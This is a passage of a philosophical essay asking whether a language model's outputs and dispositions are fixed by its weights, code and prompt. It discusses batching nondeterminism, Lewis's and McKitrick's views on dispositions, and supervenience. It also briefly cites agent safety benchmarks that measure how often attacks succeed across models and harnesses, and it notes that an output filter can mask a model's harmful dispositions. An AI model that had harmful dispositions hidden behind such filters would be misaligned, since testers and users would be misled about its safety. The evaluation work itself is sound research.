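Counting the chip and kernels as input narrows the claim a little more, because a replay is valid only for one combination of hardware and software, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found a case where even fixing the software version didn't make the output repeatable. They ran Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA H100 with greedy decoding and a batch of one. With the default attention software, repeated runs of one prompt gave two or three different texts, depending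 on the setup. This is an exception, since a forward pass usually repeats exactly on the same batch. Switching off that attention software made the runs identical, so the operator could still remove the problem beforehand.

The batch is harder to count as input because it depends on other users' requests. An operator can record it afterwards but usually can't specify it in advance. When Qi and colleagues ran the same prompts alongside different requests, using ordinary batching, the output texts matched in only 52.59 percent of comparisons. In a separate test, two of 188 requests that required a tool call produced a different call.

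Qi and colleagues' system, BlockLock, removes other users' prompts from the list of inputs that affect a result. Ordinary batching pads every prompt to the length of the longest one in the batch. A 150-token prompt gets 10 tokens of padding if the longest prompt has 160 tokens, and 40 if it has 190. One version of BlockLock instead assigns prompts to fixed widths, so the 150-token prompt might always be padded to 192. The other prompts in the batch can then change in content and length without changing any bit of its result. This took only 0.5 to 0.8 percent longer than standard batching in the same software. The guarantee holds for one batch size on one deployment, both of which the operator chooses.

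Removing an input in this way supports the determinacy premise better than adding it to the formula does. Russell called a system "relatively isolated" if, within some margin of error, it behaves the same way "however the rest of the universe may be constituted." Isolation is always in some respect; the Earth, he wrote, is isolated as regards falling bodies but not as regards tides. Similarly, a BlockLock server is isolated as regards the text of other people's requests, but an agent that searches the web isn't isolated as regards what the web contains, whichever kernels it runs on.

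The defense works differently for tool results, other people's messages, new memories and future training data, because these values don't exist on the day of release and nobody can list them. A defender can fill them in after the run, but the formula then describes something that has already happened. The defender can instead let them range over every possible value, but this is the policy reply again, a claim about how the system would respond rather than what it will do.

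So the defense stops being informative about future behavior once the list of inputs includes things that nobody can specify before the behavior occurs. Whether the batch can be specified in advance depends on how the operator runs the server. Memory can be specified in advance in some cases but not others. A tester who saves a copy of Ana's memory today can specify it when asking how the system will answer her next question, but a developer can't do so when making a claim at release about all of Ana's later conversations.

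With future inputs included, the formula may be true, but a customer, tester or regulator can't use it until those inputs arrive. This boundary may seem to concern what people know, whereas openness was supposed not to depend on knowledge, but whether the formula is informative is a separate question from whether it is true.

### Keys, locks and fragile glasses

A more modest defense is about the system's dispositions rather than what it will do. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. Perhaps the weights fix a model's dispositions, even if its surroundings determine which of them show. That depends on whether a thing keeps all its dispositions when its surroundings change.

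The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that an object's dispositions may not depend on the object alone. A key has the power to open a certain door. If a locksmith replaces the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself has not changed. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park, 2017) sets out and disputes McKitrick's definition, by which a disposition is extrinsic if an object has it but a perfect duplicate of the object might not.

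David Lewis held that there are no such dispositions. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), he claims that perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature always have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who has resolved to make one glass unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is exactly like the other glasses from its production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. A disposition of the sorcerer protects it. Lewis's other example is Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother.

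Lewis also allows that two things together can have a disposition, which suggests an answer about the key. The key is disposed to turn any lock of a certain shape, and it keeps that disposition even if the locksmith changes the lock. The key and the old lock together were disposed to open the door.

Copies of a model are nearly perfect duplicates, since their weights are the same numbers. Suppose a shop connects one copy to its payment system and leaves another unconnected. On McKitrick's view, the first copy may have a power to pay refunds that the second lacks. On Lewis's view, both copies are disposed to write a refund command when a customer complains in a certain way, but only the first copy together with the payment system is disposed to pay. Both descriptions fit the facts, but Lewis's is more useful here because it separates what a developer can change by training from what the shop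 can change by disconnecting the payment system. It also gives the modest defense its best chance of succeeding, since the weights are then a large part of what fixes the model's own dispositions.

A disposition can also be present without showing. Poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it. Someone who also takes the antidote survives, though the poison is no different. Some philosophers say the antidote masks the poison's disposition. Lewis suspects this may be only a matter of "book-keeping," because one could instead say that poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it without the antidote. Either way, a filter that deletes a model's harmful replies before anyone sees them works like an antidote. A tester who sees only the filtered product can't tell whether the model is harmless or the filter is masking its disposition to give harmful replies, but someone who downloads the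 weights and runs them without the filter will find out.

### Which dispositions belong to the model?

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the general point that the same outputs in a sample of conditions can come from different dispositions. A low rate of harm could come from the model's training or from the software around it. Changing one while holding the other constant helps separate their effects.

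*V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested the safety of programming agents. In the Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2 percent of ordinary tasks, but the share of attacks that succeeded against them differed by 39.3 percentage points. Because both models ran in the same harness, this difference came from the models, at least in that harness. *HarnessRisk* (2026) kept the model the same and found that changing the harness could make attacks more than four times as successful. It concludes that safety tests should cover each combination of model and harness.

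The harness also affects some models more than others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models in four setups each and recorded the gap between the safest and least safe setup on each benchmark.

| Model | Average gap between setups, in points | Safe responses overall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.7 | 66.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 17.3 | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.2 | 80.5% |
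| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 70.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.1 | 89.2% |

Gemini's steadiness looks like a disposition of the model, since the others were less steady in the same setups, though its average covers only three benchmarks. DeepSeek's overall figure of 66.8 percent is a poor candidate for such a disposition, because it averages very different results from different setups, and a different choice of setups would have changed it. The models in this table are no longer the newest, but the problem may not fade as models improve. *V³AST-Bench* found that the harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

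Whether a disposition belongs to the model alone or to a larger system can matter for more than safety. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses philosophers who decide whether an agent has beliefs and desires by looking at its behavioral dispositions as a whole. If many of those dispositions belong only to the model together with its memory and tools, then on this view any beliefs would belong to that larger system, just as Otto's beliefs belong to Otto together with his notebook.

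### What each side affirms

Philosophers call the relation in dispute supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if things can't differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colors and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the arrangement of molecules. But El Greco didn't paint the copy, and it would sell for much less, so authorship and price don't supervene on that arrangement. The word "can't" may mean that logic rules out a difference, or only that the laws of nature do.

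With this term, the two positions are easy to state:

- **The defender** affirms that two runs can't differ in output without differing in at least one of the eleven inputs.
- **The critic** affirms that two runs can differ in output without differing in weights, code or prompt.

Both statements can be true, and the evidence supports both. But people usually state the determinacy premise as a different claim, that output supervenes on weights and code alone. Anyone who defends that claim by adding inputs has accepted the critic's statement. A chatbot's reply is like the painting's price, which depends partly on the canvas and partly on things that studying the canvas would not reveal.

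The defender's statement is also weaker than it sounds. Supervenience is a pattern in which differences go together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* reports a long-standing worry that this pattern may only indicate that one thing determines another, without being that relation. For example, everything supervenes on itself. *Causal Agent Replay* replays the model's recorded output, which is a sensible way to investigate a failure. But counting that output as input would be an empty defense of the premise, because it would make the model's output a function of itself.

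### Open without chance

The critic's argument holds even if physics is completely deterministic. In that case, the state of the world on the morning of the Feynman experiment had already settled every text the model would write. But some of those texts continued with "Queens" and others with "New York City," in the same world and with the same weights, code and prompt, so those three items don't settle the continuation without a further fact, the batch.

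Chance in physics doesn't make a reply open relative to the model, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world where determinism is false because particles appear spontaneously, but only once every thousand years in a region a thousand light-years in radius. A server there with a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels could still give the same answer to the same prompt every day for centuries, if its chips lasted. An engineer can therefore investigate whether a reply is open relative to a model's weights, code and prompt by running the prompt in two different batches, without knowing whether physics is deterministic.
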